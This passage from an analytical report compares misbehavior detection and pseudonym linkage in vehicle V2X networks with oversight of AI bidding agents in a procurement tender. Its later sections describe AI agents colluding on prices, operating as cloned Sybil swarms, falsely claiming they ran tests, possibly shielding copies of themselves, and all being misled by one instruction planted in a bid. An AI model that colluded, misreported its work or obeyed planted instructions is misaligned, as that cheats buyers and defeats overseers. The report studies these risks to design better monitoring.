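| Revoke a device | Misbehavior authority, certificate authority, registration authority, both linkage authorities | The device's current seeds, for the public revocation list |
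| Bar a device from new certificates | Misbehavior authority, certificate authority, registration authority | An entry on the registration authority's internal blacklist |

To bar a device, the certificate authority supplies a hash of the request that led to the suspicious certificate. The misbehavior authority passes the hash to the registration authority, which finds the matching enrollment certificate and blocks it without revealing which certificate it blocked.

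Even if it received only one-word answers, a misbehavior authority that could ask as often as it liked could sort every certificate it had collected by device. Brecht and colleagues "strongly recommend" that the other authorities demand proof that each request is authorized, limit the number of requests and the information they return, and log every request for regular audits. They leave open exactly what a linkage authority should reveal and when.

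Other researchers have chosen privacy over the ability to investigate. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes a scheme called PUCA in which nobody can trace a pseudonym back to its vehicle.

### If the authorities themselves collude

Several pairs of authorities could each defeat these protections by sharing their records. The registration authority knows which device made each request, and the certificate authority knows which certificate resulted, so together they could identify every car. The certificate authority and either linkage authority could link all the certificates of any device. The two linkage authorities could combine their halves and look for the resulting values in broadcast messages. Two dishonest authorities could therefore link certificates in bulk, even though an honest investigation needs three authorities to answer one question about two certificates.

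Cryptography can't prevent this, because each authority holds its records legitimately. Drivers couldn't notice it either, since copying a database doesn't alter any certificate. The system is meant to catch dishonest insiders, but it also depends on its own insiders not colluding. Its designers therefore require separate organizations to run these functions, and the misbehavior authority must be independent of the other three so that it can't get around the limits on its requests. A relay that hides each car's network address must also be independent of the authorities that receive the car's requests and reports.

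It is hard to tell how well this separation works in practice. Several commercial vendors now issue certificates for American deployments, according to USDOT. But *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report by the industry association 5GAA, found that the United States and Canada had no commonly accepted policy for these vendors and no accepted way for third parties to verify that a vendor operates securely. Europe has a common policy, and outside auditors can check compliance with it.

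Barbera also found that, in the model, an attacker who stole a key from the certificate authority or a linkage authority could forge messages. Tamarin also found an attack that needed no stolen key, because the registration authority did not sign its requests to the certificate authority. This attack may be less serious in a real system, since Brecht and colleagues specify protected connections between the authorities.

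### Agents are cheap to copy

The limit of 20 identities per car depends on a physical object, because an attacker who wants 40 needs a second certified unit. *Identity Amortization* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist John Douceur introduced the Sybil attack, in which one entity presents several identities, and showed that a distributed system generally can't prevent it without a logically central authority. To limit identities in the same way, an authority for AI agents would also need something it could count, as certified units can be counted in cars.

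The number of agents doesn't show how many operators control them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, points out that an operator can duplicate an agent at almost no cost. Methods for proving that an account belongs to a unique human, such as biometrics, don't work for software. Otsuka and colleagues describe hundreds of copies of an agent running at once, each presenting the same credential to inflate a vote or a reputation score. Humans need accomplices to rig a vote this way, but an agent's operator needs only enough computing power. Tying the credential to particular hardware makes copying more expensive, but the operator can buy more machines.

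An operator can also give each copy its own credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this threat as a "Sybil swarm" of agents whose identities are individually valid. In Xu and colleagues' tests of AgentDID, their blockchain identifier system, fees stayed below one dollar. If the city in the laptop tender required at least three bids and the platform accepted such identifiers without further checks, supplier C could submit all three for a few dollars.

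Counting principals makes more sense. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent identity to a verified legal entity, using a cryptographic proof that can confirm the verification without exposing the underlying documents. This would make each false bidder more expensive and identify someone to hold responsible. But supplier C could still register two subsidiaries and give each an agent. The $16,500 the city overpaid in the rigged laptop tender would easily cover the registration fees. The platform would therefore need to know who owns the bidding companies, which signatures don't show.

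Finding that two agents share a principal matters where the rules depend on the agents being independent, as with competing bids, votes or reviews. The link alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because one company may have good reasons to run thousands of agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 144 machine identities per human in large organizations.

### Collusion between different principals

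In the original laptop tender, suppliers A and B are separate companies with separate owners. A linkage authority for agents would compare their credentials and correctly report that they have different principals. Linking shows when several identities belong to one actor, so it would not detect the agreement between A and B. That result could do harm if the city took it as proof that the bids were independent.

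The number of actors an authority identifies also depends on whether it records owners or operators. If A and B hired the same contractor to run their agents, a register of owners would list two principals, while a register of operators would list one. This question hardly arises for cars, because each certificate belongs to one unit in one vehicle.

Linking could still help to expose collusion over time. Suppose that A and B take turns winning six tenders, and that their agents use new pseudonyms each time. The platform's records would show twelve names, each appearing once. An auditor who could link the names would see two companies alternating perfectly. If each company had an even chance of winning every time, perfect alternation would occur by luck once in 32 cases. The pattern would justify a closer look, but it would not prove collusion, because a supplier that has just won may be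 short of stock for the next tender.

No participant can see such a pattern alone, since each can inspect only its own agent. Reid and colleagues suggest shared monitoring that combines data from all participants.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the auditor

Companies that bid for public contracts have a weaker claim to anonymity than private drivers, but a rival that could link all of a company's agents might learn which parts it was buying, from whom, and how urgently. Encryption would not fully solve this. Otsuka and colleagues note that even if a credential's contents stay hidden, each check leaves a record of when it took place and who asked for it. Together, these records show what a company's agents are doing. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that useful audit logs must link events across agents and time, that privacy requires keeping those events unlinked, and that no current framework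 achieves both.

The vehicle system is a partial compromise because it hides the links from the public and from any single authority but lets several authorities together recover them. If bidding agents knew each other only by changing pseudonyms that an auditor could link, A and B might also find it harder to check on each other, while investigating them would be no harder. The benefit might be small, however, because A could identify itself to B with an agreed phrase or a characteristic price, and the city might have to publish the winner's name.

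A more basic difficulty is knowing which identities to investigate. In a vehicle network, someone reports a suspicious message, and the misbehavior authority needs to compare only a few certificates. An auditor looking for collusion has no particular pair of bids to check, because a pattern of bidders taking turns becomes visible only after their pseudonyms have been linked. Comparing every pair among 1,000 pseudonymous bids would take 499,500 queries, far more than any sensible limit would allow. The auditor would therefore need standing permission to link all the bids in a market, and the bidders would have to trust that auditor with much more than the vehicle system entrusts to any one authority.

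## Misbehavior and the evidence for it

A car that reports the sender of a suspicious message has to include evidence. Whether AI agents could report one another the same way depends on what counts as misbehavior and what evidence of it a third party could check.

### Two definitions

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes Europe's standards for V2X messages. Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines *misbehavior* as transmitting false or misleading information, or information that the local policy does not authorize, whether on purpose or not. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) defines it more narrowly as transmitting incorrect data, whether on purpose or not.

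A unit that floods the radio channel with accurate messages misbehaves by ETSI's definition, which includes sending messages at the wrong rate, but not by 5GAA's, which leaves out transmission rates and attacks that only overload the network. 5GAA's definition explicitly includes incorrect data sent to the misbehavior authority, so it also counts a false accusation as misbehavior.

Both 5GAA and ETSI count honest faults as misbehavior. A satellite receiver that loses its signal in a tunnel can make a car report the wrong position, and the car behind may brake just as hard as it would for a deliberate lie. 5GAA counts a message as misbehavior when it differs from physical reality by more than the industry's accepted margin of error. Neither definition requires an investigator to establish what the sender intended. The investigator only needs to compare the message with the physical world or,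 under ETSI's definition, with a rule.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a driver tampers with his car so that it broadcasts a hazard warning that traffic has slowed to 15 km/h while he is driving at 90 km/h on a clear road. In Europe, cars send such warnings separately from the regular status messages that give their position and speed, and a car behind him receives both.

The receiving car runs *detectors*, each of which checks for one kind of inconsistency. One detector on ETSI's list raises a flag if the speed in the sender's next status message is more than twice the speed in the warning. Another checks whether cars within 100 meters of the sender are driving faster than a threshold such as 80 km/h. The car's software then combines the results with other data to determine whether the warning is suspicious.

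Next, the car must decide whether to report. ETSI doesn't require a report for every suspicious message and leaves the choice to the system's designers, who have to ration the car's computing time, storage and connection. 5GAA also sees a free-rider problem, because reporting may reduce drivers' privacy and each manufacturer would rather rely on reports from other manufacturers' cars.

If the car does report, it gathers the evidence, signs the report with the key of its current pseudonym certificate, and encrypts it for the misbehavior authority. It may store the report until it has a connection, for instance at a charging station, at a garage or over home Wi-Fi. The car doesn't wait for an answer, so reporting can't prevent the first needless braking, and each car has to protect itself in the meantime.

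On the way, the report may pass through a preprocessing stage. This stage could shuffle reports from many cars to protect the reporters' privacy, group reports about the same event, or check whether the reporting car is reliable. ETSI mentions that a manufacturer could run this stage and use its own fleet's reports to diagnose faults.

The authority then identifies the device at fault, which may require linking its certificates, and determines what happened and how serious it was. Finally, it chooses a response, such as revocation. 5GAA points out that the European system has no linkage authorities, so the American method of tracing several ghost cars to one device doesn't work there. In 2022, 5GAA also said that how much evidence an authority needs to conclude that a device misbehaved was an open question. ETSI's standard specifies what a report must contain, but not how the authority should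 judge it.

### Why the original message must be in the report

ETSI requires a report to contain:

- the identities of the reporting and reported stations, which are their pseudonyms and not their owners' names
- the service involved, such as hazard warnings
- the observations, meaning which detectors raised a flag
- the original messages that triggered them, with the sender's certificate
- any other evidence that those detectors require, such as map data or sensor readings

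The original signed message lets the authority repeat the check itself, here by comparing 15 km/h with 90 km/h. It also proves that a device with the reported car's key sent the message. If reporters only had to describe what they received, a driver could make up an accusation against any car.

How much the authority can verify depends on what the message conflicts with. ETSI sorts detectors into five classes on this basis:

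| Class | What the detector finds | Road example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An implausible value in the message itself | A truck reports a speed of 300 km/h | The message |
| 2 | A conflict with earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | A car reports 20 meters per second, but its position moves 60 meters in one second | Both messages |
| 3 | A conflict with what the receiver knows about the area | A car drives at open-road speed where the map shows a building | The message, and if necessary the map data |
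| 4 | A conflict with the receiver's own sensors | A car reports a position where the receiver's radar finds an empty lane | The message, and if necessary the radar reading |
| 5 | A conflict with other types of message or with other senders | Two cars report the same position | All the conflicting messages |

When one car's signed messages contradict each other, the authority can verify the contradiction from those messages alone, without trusting the reporter or knowing which message is false. If two cars claim the same position, their signed messages prove that at least one car is wrong, but not which. If the report depends on a radar reading, the authority has only the reporter's word for the decisive fact, even though the reporter signs the reading.

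Conflicts between a car's own messages are useful because physics ties the values together. Shahriar and colleagues split each car's motion into two directions so that software can check these ties. In one direction, the position should change by

Δx = v cos θ · Δt

where v is the speed, θ the angle between the car's heading and that direction, and Δt the time between messages. A car that reports 20 meters per second at an angle of 60° should move 10 meters in that direction each second. An attacker who falsifies only the speed breaks this equation.

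A more careful attacker changes several values so that they still agree with each other. Of the 35 attacks that Shahriar and colleagues tested, 29 altered a single value and six altered the heading and turn rate together. Their detector, which learns what honest traffic looks like, did better than the alternatives on 20 of the 35 and had a particular advantage on attacks that altered both. The driver with the invented traffic jam could lower the speed in his status messages and adjust his reported positions to match. The receiver would then need its radar or messages from other cars to catch him.

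### How well detectors work

Researchers usually test detectors on simulated traffic, where they know which messages are false. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) published *VeReMi*, a dataset that lets different teams test their detectors on the same attacks. Its five original attacks all involved false positions. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, an extended version in 2020 added sensor errors and further attacks, including false speeds and delayed messages.

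The newest version, VeReMi NextGen (2026), simulates the German city of Ingolstadt and has 15 types of attack. It uses separate parts of the city for training and testing, so a detector can't score well by memorizing particular roads. Its developers report that the attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) compared two detectors on five attacks from the 2020 version. The first learns by trial and error from sequences of messages and is penalized more for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm. The second, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. Sedar and Kalalas also removed up to 20% of the values, because real cars often miss messages or lose sensor data.

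The scores are F1 scores, which combine *precision* (P), the share of flagged messages that are really false, with *recall* (R), the share of false messages that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a detector that flags 100 messages, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 30 false messages has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.82. The table gives results for complete data and for data with 20% of the values removed completely at random, the missing-data pattern that was hardest for both detectors.

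| Attack | Sequence detector, complete | XGBoost, complete | Sequence detector, 20% missing | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same false position every time | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| True position shifted by a fixed distance | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Correct but delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

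With complete data, both detectors did worst on delayed messages, whose values had all been true a moment earlier. The sequence detector did better overall, but XGBoost did slightly better on two attacks when data were missing.

The ranking reversed when an attacker exploited the missing values. Sedar and Kalalas filled them with numbers close to the average for honest cars, shifting the ones that normally vary most. With only 1% of the values missing, 72% to 74% of these attacks got past the sequence detector, compared with less than 5% for XGBoost. The sequence detector still classified about 90% of messages correctly. A detector with high overall accuracy can therefore be seriously weak against an attacker who knows roughly what normal traffic looks like.

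Other teams report less encouraging results. *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (Anwer, Faroog and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 0.626 on VeReMi data, meaning that the detector missed more than a third of the attacks. The method it was compared with did far worse, with a recall of 0.074. The two studies used different methods and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the detectors, and no single figure describes how well V2X detection works.

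### What simulated attacks can't show

Attacks are far more common in these datasets than they are likely to be on the road. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labeled version of the 2020 data with 3.2 million records, about 40% of the records are attacks. The difference has a large effect on precision. If a share p of all messages is false, and a detector flags a share r of the false messages and a share f of the honest ones, then

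precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

If a detector catches 98% of false messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, over 98% of its flags on this dataset would be correct. On a road where one message in 10,000 is false, only about 1% of its flags would be correct, and the rest would be against honest cars. Waiting for several flags or several reporters would help, provided their errors have different causes.

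Most datasets also leave out how drivers and cars react to false messages. VeReMi NextGen adds its attacks by editing recorded messages after the simulation ends, so no simulated car brakes in response to one. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) built a simulation with 76 attack profiles in which 150 cars do react. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 meters per second, and the car behind accelerated and hit it.

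In another run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Car A acted on the message and began to move, then truthfully reported its own movement. Car B received A's report and accelerated too. A's message was true, so no detector should flag it, but it still passed on the effect of the lie.

The collision counts are harder to interpret. False speed reports raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, but four of the nine attack groups produced slightly fewer collisions than normal traffic. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario with fixed random settings, and turned off the simulator's safe-speed check while cars followed message-based commands. The experiment shows how an attack can spread, but its results can't be used to predict how many accidents real attacks would cause.

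Researchers chose the attacks in all these tests, so the scores don't measure how well a detector would handle an attack nobody has thought of, or how often real drivers would try one.

### The same checks on bidding agents

The simplest checks from vehicle networks carry over best. A procurement platform can reject a bid with a negative price or a delivery date in the past, just as a car can reject a message reporting an impossible speed. The platform can also check bids against each agent's permissions. If a delegation credential limits supplier C's agent to bids under $100,000 and the agent signs a bid of $115,000, anyone can verify the violation from the two documents. This requires a signature on the bid itself, which A2A doesn't provide, so the platform would have to add one.

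Conflicts between an agent's messages are harder to interpret than conflicts between a car's reported positions, because nothing like physics limits how an agent's statements can change. If C's agent reports 400 laptops in stock on Monday and 40 on Tuesday, C may have sold 360. If it lowers its price, it is bargaining. A clear contradiction requires a statement that shouldn't change, such as a promise to hold a price until Friday. ETSI's list has a similar check for values that should stay the same between messages.

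Where vehicles use a road map, a platform could use product catalogs and company registers. If C's agent offers a laptop with a processor that the manufacturer never sold in that model, the catalog would show that the offer is false. ETSI also lists statistical checks, which could flag a traffic jam reported between midnight and 6 a.m. because one is unlikely then on a normal road. A platform could similarly flag bids far above earlier prices, which would be one of the few checks that might detect a rigged tender.

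A price history can hide collusion because the bidders created it. If A and B had rigged every laptop tender for three years, A's bid of $108,000 would look normal. Checking a vehicle's reported position against a map avoids this problem because drivers' false reports don't change the map.

Tool logs can be used to check an agent's claims, much as radar is used to check a vehicle's. An agent that writes software might claim that all its tests passed when the log shows that it never ran them. C's agent might claim to have reserved 400 laptops when the warehouse's system has no reservation. This evidence can be stronger than a radar reading if an independent company runs the warehouse and signs its own records, because a third party could then check both the claim and the record. If C runs the warehouse, or if the agent can edit its own log, the record is little better as evidence than the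 claim itself.

Messages from different senders can also conflict. If C and D promise the city the same 400 laptops, identified by serial number, at least one promise is false, as when two cars report the same position. A single agent might also contradict itself by telling the city that the laptops are in stock and the manufacturer that it has none. Anyone with both signed messages could prove the contradiction, but neither recipient would normally see the other's message.

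An agent could therefore file a useful report when another agent exceeds its permissions, breaks a fixed promise, misdescribes a product, claims work it hasn't done, or promises the same goods twice. In each case, a third party can compare a signed message with a rule or a reliable record.

### Why collusion fits poorly

5GAA's definition of misbehavior would not cover the rigged laptop tender, because neither bid contains incorrect data. ETSI's could cover it if the platform prohibited bidders from coordinating their prices, since sending information against local policy counts as misbehavior. The larger obstacle is finding evidence that bidders broke the rule. Anyone can see from a bid whether it exceeds a price limit, but the bid doesn't show whether the bidder chose the price independently.

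A collusion detector would need to measure things for which no sensor exists. One is intent, such as whether B's agent was trying to win when it bid $112,000. Another is a fair price. A bid $108,000 for an order it could have filled profitably for $90,000, but only A knows the lower figure. The detector would also need to measure whether agents are honest when they review each other's work. If one agent approves another's report of a security flaw, a third can test whether the flaw exists, but not whether the reviewer believed the report or was returning a favor. Staged tests can provide indirect evidence of these things, but not a measurement to include in a report about a single message.

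Detectors that compare several senders are also weak against collusion, because they flag disagreement. Some schemes that ETSI describes treat a hazard warning as more credible when more stations confirm it, which is reasonable on the road as long as the stations are independent. In a tender, bids that agree too closely may be a sign of collusion. If all four suppliers bid about $110,000, such a check would count their agreement as evidence that $110,000 is the going rate.

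The effects of collusion can also spread through honest messages, as the attacker's lie spread from car A to car B. Supplier C's agent might see that the last contract went for $108,000 and raise its next bid, without knowing that suppliers A and B had rigged the price. C's bid would be genuine, and anyone who reported it would be accusing the wrong supplier.

Suppose supplier D suspects A and B of colluding and tries to report them in ETSI's format. D can name both agents and attach their signed bids and the remark "Shipping looks slow this month". But D has nothing to enter as an observation, because none of these messages can be shown to be false. The authority could verify every signature and still have no reason to find against anyone. D could add that A and B have taken turns winning, but that would justify an investigation at most.

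Open collusion is the exception. If A's agent signed a message offering to take the laptops and leave B the monitors, a report would need only that message and the platform's rule, both of which a third party could check. If A had also attested that it bid independently, the two signed statements would contradict each other. But on a private channel, only B's agent would receive the offer, and it would have little reason to report an agreement that benefits its own principal.

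## When witnesses collude

When a misbehavior report depends on the reporter's own radar reading, the authority has to decide whether to believe the reporter. It can wait until several witnesses agree, but their agreement is good evidence only if they reached it independently.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose a car receives five reports of a traffic jam on a road that is jammed 0.1% of the time. Each passing car reports a jam with a probability of 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. A single report is nine times as likely if there is a jam, so it raises the probability of a jam from 0.1% to only 0.9%. Five independent reports are 9⁵, or 59,049, times as likely if there is a jam, so together they raise the probability to 98%.

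Now suppose there is a 1% chance that one attacker controls all five senders and would report a jam in any case. The five reports are then only about 59 times likelier when the jam is real:

(0.99 × 0.9⁵ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1⁵ + 0.01) ≈ 59

The probability of a jam drops from 98% to about 6%. If q is the chance that one attacker controls every witness, the likelihood ratio in favor of a jam can never exceed 1/q, or 100 in the example, however many witnesses agree. More witnesses help only if they make it less likely that one attacker controls them all.

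### Matching lies and joint accusations

Colluding insiders can tell the same false story and so pass checks that look for disagreement. Two cars that report a nonexistent truck at the same position confirm each other, and an honest car that sees an empty lane then looks faulty.

Insiders can also collude to accuse an honest participant. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh et al., 2025) describes a system in which vehicles vote on each other. A car sends a central authority an upvote if its sensors confirm another car's data, a downvote if they contradict it, and no vote if it can't tell. The authority divides time into windows, which lasted 20 seconds in the experiments. A downvote in one window gives a vehicle a yellow flag. If another downvote arrives in a later window before that flag expires, the vehicle gets a red flag, and the authority bans it and revokes its certificates.

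Two colluding cars can therefore have an honest car banned. One car can't do this alone because CATS limits how often each car may downvote. After the attack, the accusers must wait much longer to downvote again than their victim must wait to return. Asavisanu and colleagues conclude that such attacks can't be sustained at scale. That is plausible if the attacker wants to shut down a city's network, but an attacker who wants to remove one car from one junction needs to succeed only once.

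In simulated rush hours in Berlin and Boston, with over 27,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, CATS took less than 58 seconds on average to ban a misbehaving vehicle. The share of misbehaving vehicles ranged from 0.2% to 20%. However, the deliberate attackers voted truthfully and the cars with faulty sensors downvoted everyone, so the results don't show how well CATS would withstand coordinated accusations.

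*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can make an honest vehicle look faulty, with defenses flagging or suppressing the targeted vehicle in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Because of this risk, *Blackchain* (2017), a proposal for holding vehicles accountable for their messages, sets two conditions for revocation. The misbehavior authority must be able to check the evidence objectively and to notice when someone is attacking the revocation system itself.

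Requiring more accusers offers little protection if the authority counts certificates instead of cars. If it revokes any device reported under 20 different certificates, one tampered American car can on its own sign 20 reports with its 20 valid certificates and get an honest car revoked.

### The honest majority in numbers

Voting schemes usually assume that most witnesses are honest. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) gives the example of an icy road. If every passing vehicle detects the ice and most vehicles are honest, a simple majority vote shows whether the road is really icy. Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues observe in *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) that schemes based on reputation or trust often make the same assumption. Checks on the content of a message don't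 need this assumption, because they can reject an impossible speed however many cars report it.

If honest witnesses never err, a majority vote among 20 witnesses ties with 10 colluders and fails with 11. Real witnesses make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. Let c be the share of witnesses who collude on a false answer to a yes-or-no question, and p the probability that an honest witness answers correctly. On average, a share (1 − c)p of the votes is correct, so the vote tends to fail when

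c > 1 − 1/(2p).

With p at 90%, colluders need about 44% of the votes, and with p at 70% they need only 29%.

Colluders may need an even smaller share of the cars present, because honest cars that can't see the event don't vote. Suppose 20 cars are near a junction and four of them collude. If only three of the 16 honest cars have a clear view, the colluders win the vote four to three, even though they make up only 20% of the cars.

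An honest majority across a city also doesn't guarantee an honest majority in each group of cars. If 20% of the city's cars collude and the cars mix at random, colluders form a majority in about 6% of groups of five. Colluders who drive together can have a majority wherever they go.

### Experiments with more attackers

Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect to see around obstacles, which engineers call *cooperative perception*. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested coordinated false data on a simulated dataset in which five vehicles combine processed readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A single attacker controlled one to four of the vehicles and made small changes to their data, calculated to make the combined picture as wrong as possible by hiding real objects and adding false ones.

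The table gives results for two attacking vehicles out of five, using one of the tested methods for combining the data. The scores are average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how accurately the system detects objects. The ranges cover three ways of calculating the changes.

| Situation | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Five honest vehicles share data | 80.7 |
| One vehicle uses only its own sensors | 56.4 |
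| Two of five attack, no defense | 10.7 to 17.0 |
| Two of five attack, with the new defense | 68.8 to 71.9 |

The attackers were a minority, yet the group did far worse than a car that ignored everyone else. The honest majority couldn't outvote them because the software blends all five contributions into one picture.

The new defense compares each picture with an earlier one. If two successive pictures contain D₁ and D₂ objects, and M of these match, their similarity is

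J = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M).

If two pictures each have ten objects and nine match, their similarity, J, is 0.82. If only four match, J is 0.25. J averaged about 0.8 in honest data and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

For each new picture, the software splits the vehicles into two groups and combines each group's data separately. It then compares both results with the last picture it accepted. A group should pass this check only if it contains no attacker. If the splits are random and there are k attackers, a given group has roughly a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of containing none of them, so a pass rate of one in four suggests two attackers. The vehicles that are never in a passing group are the most likely attackers.

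This method identified every attacker, even when four of the five vehicles were attacking. With two attackers, it also wrongly flagged 6% of the honest vehicles. It needed between two and five pictures on average with five vehicles, but up to 500 in a simulation with 20 vehicles. The method assumes that the first picture is correct instead of assuming that most vehicles are honest. Attackers who were present from the start, or who changed the picture very gradually, might therefore escape detection.

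Chen, Lai and colleagues, in *Malicious attack detection based on traffic-flow information fusion*, raised the density of attackers from 5% to 60% in simulated Luxembourg traffic. The attackers used valid pseudonyms to invent ghost cars. Methods that rely on neighboring cars as observers get worse as attackers multiply, but the paper's method got better on all four types of attack. It relies partly on loop detectors, wire coils in the road that count passing vehicles. If 12 cars report positions on a road but the detectors have counted only nine entering it, three may be ghosts. The more ghosts there are, the larger the gap between the two counts.

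The method was less reliable when attackers were rare. At an attacker density of 10%, it missed 28% of cases of one attack in which ghost cars fake a traffic jam. Loop detectors also miss cars that join the road from a parking lot, which makes an honest count look suspicious. The method shows only that a road has ghost cars, so the authority still has to find out who created them.

### Defenses and their costs

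Colluding vehicles can't change what a loop detector has counted, no matter how many matching reports they send. *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco et al., 2026) tests cameras at traffic lights for a similar purpose. The system raises an alarm if the camera detects no vehicle within two meters of the position a car reports. In the simulation, 27 of 536 vehicles faked emergency braking and then blended back into the traffic. Every camera alarm was correct, regardless of how many of the 43 traffic lights took part.

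The researchers compared the cameras with a system based on vehicle reports. The report-based system's precision fell from just over 0.4 when 10% of vehicles reported to about 0.23 when all of them did. The researchers explain that the extra vehicles supplied partly redundant information, which made false alarms more likely. The attackers in this test didn't file false reports together, so more witnesses can make a verdict worse even without collusion.

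Cameras are expensive to install and maintain, may not be worth the cost on quiet roads, and record everyone who passes. Precision was perfect in the simulation but may be lower on real roads, because satellite positioning near tall buildings can be off by up to five meters, more than the system tolerates. The design also assumes that the roadside equipment can be fully trusted, so whoever controls a camera could falsely incriminate any car that passes it.

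**Reputation.** If the authority gives more weight to witnesses with good records, a few reliable ones can outweigh many strangers. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) give each participant a prior level of trust and update it as evidence arrives. For example, a police car with a weight of 0.9 would outweigh five colluding strangers weighted 0.1 each. Weighting by trust avoids the limit of earlier methods, which could tolerate at most half of the participants being compromised. But someone has to decide whom to trust at the start, and an attacker who takes over a trusted car gains its influence.

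To keep the calculations manageable, MATE treats each participant's trustworthiness as independent of everyone else's. It therefore cannot represent the suspicion that if one car is lying, its partner probably is too.

A good reputation can also hide a dangerous lie. Suppose that a car correctly reports 20 objects in every frame but always leaves out one oncoming vehicle. It is right about 95% of the time, however long anyone observes it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, address this by keeping a separate trust score for a car's reports about each suspicious object. The lowest of these scores limits the car's overall trust. To judge a car, the software uses only the other cars' reports and gives the evidence a weight of

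w = λ|2q − 1|,

where q is the other cars' degree of belief that the object exists and λ is a constant. The weight is zero when the others are evenly divided and greatest when they are certain.

They tested the method against a single attacker, but two could do more harm, and the formula may explain why. Suppose three equally trusted cars are on a road, and two of them falsely report a truck. When the software evaluates either liar, the other two cars disagree, so q is near 0.5, the evidence gets almost no weight, and the liar keeps its trust. When it evaluates the honest car, both of the others report the truck, so q is near 1, the evidence gets nearly its full weight, and the honest car loses trust.

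**Linking reporters.** The authority could ask a linkage authority whether the accusers' certificates belong to the same device. If one car signed all 20 reports, comparing one certificate with the other 19 would prove it. Showing that no two accusers share a device could take 190 comparisons. Reporters would lose some privacy, so fewer drivers might let their cars report. CATS avoids the comparisons because its authority knows each voter's real identity, but drivers must trust that authority not to reconstruct their journeys. Neither approach would detect collusion among 20 drivers who each use their own car.

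**Penalties for false reports.** If accusers risk losing something, they have a reason to be careful. Suppose a reporter earns a reward b when the authority confirms a report and pays a penalty f when it rejects one. Reporting is worthwhile only if the reporter's confidence exceeds

f / (f + b).

If a witness earns $1,000 for a confirmed report and pays $4,000 for a rejected one, they should be at least 80% sure before reporting. Without a reward, any penalty makes silence the safer choice, and car owners already gain little from reporting. Penalties can also punish honest witnesses if the authority confirms reports by counting votes. Colluders who form a majority would confirm each other's accusations, and an honest witness who contradicted them would pay the penalty.

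### Agents as witnesses

The city in the laptop tender could ask AI agents to review the bids and messages for signs of collusion. If 20 reviewers find nothing wrong, that is less reassuring when they are all copies of one model, because they are likely to share blind spots. If one copy fails to see that "Shipping looks slow this month" is odd for a supplier with a full warehouse, the others may well miss it too.

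A standard formula in statistics shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their judgments is only as informative as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 reviewers are worth about two, and adding more can never raise the figure above two. The bids from agents on the same model that Xu, Wu and colleagues studied had a correlation of only 0.053. At that level, 20 reviewers would be worth about ten. But this figure comes from ordinary pricing decisions, and reviewers on the same model may make much more similar mistakes on a message written to deceive them.

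Copies of a model also undermine the honest-majority assumption, because an attacker can compromise them all at once. To control 11 of 20 cars, an attacker would normally have to tamper with 11 units, unless the cars share a software flaw. But if 20 copies of a model read the same bid, one instruction planted in the bid could mislead all of them.

The city could use models from different companies. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. Variety would probably make reviewers more independent too, although models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

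An agent that recognizes collusion also has to report it. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying bidding agents a bounty for each report that an overseer confirms. A platform could also run agents that only watch the market and earn rewards for finding hidden coordination. Other agents could disturb the market to see whether a suspicious pattern persists.

Bidding agents may have reasons not to report collusion. Monitoring others distracts them from their own work, and colluders might punish an informer in later tenders. An agent could also have learned to keep prices high without any internal representation of colluding, in which case it would have nothing to report.

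A platform could measure how readily a model reports other agents by staging tenders in which a planted agent openly proposes to rig the bids. It should vary who makes the proposal, because a model might report a stranger but shield a copy of itself. Its willingness to report might also depend on whether its own principal would profit from the rigged tender. An agent that reports every proposal in a test may behave differently when it is instructed to maximize profit.

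### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities use *leniency programs* to get colluders to testify against each other. The first company to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment. Idowu and colleagues describe the European truck cartel, in which MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received reductions in their fines that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

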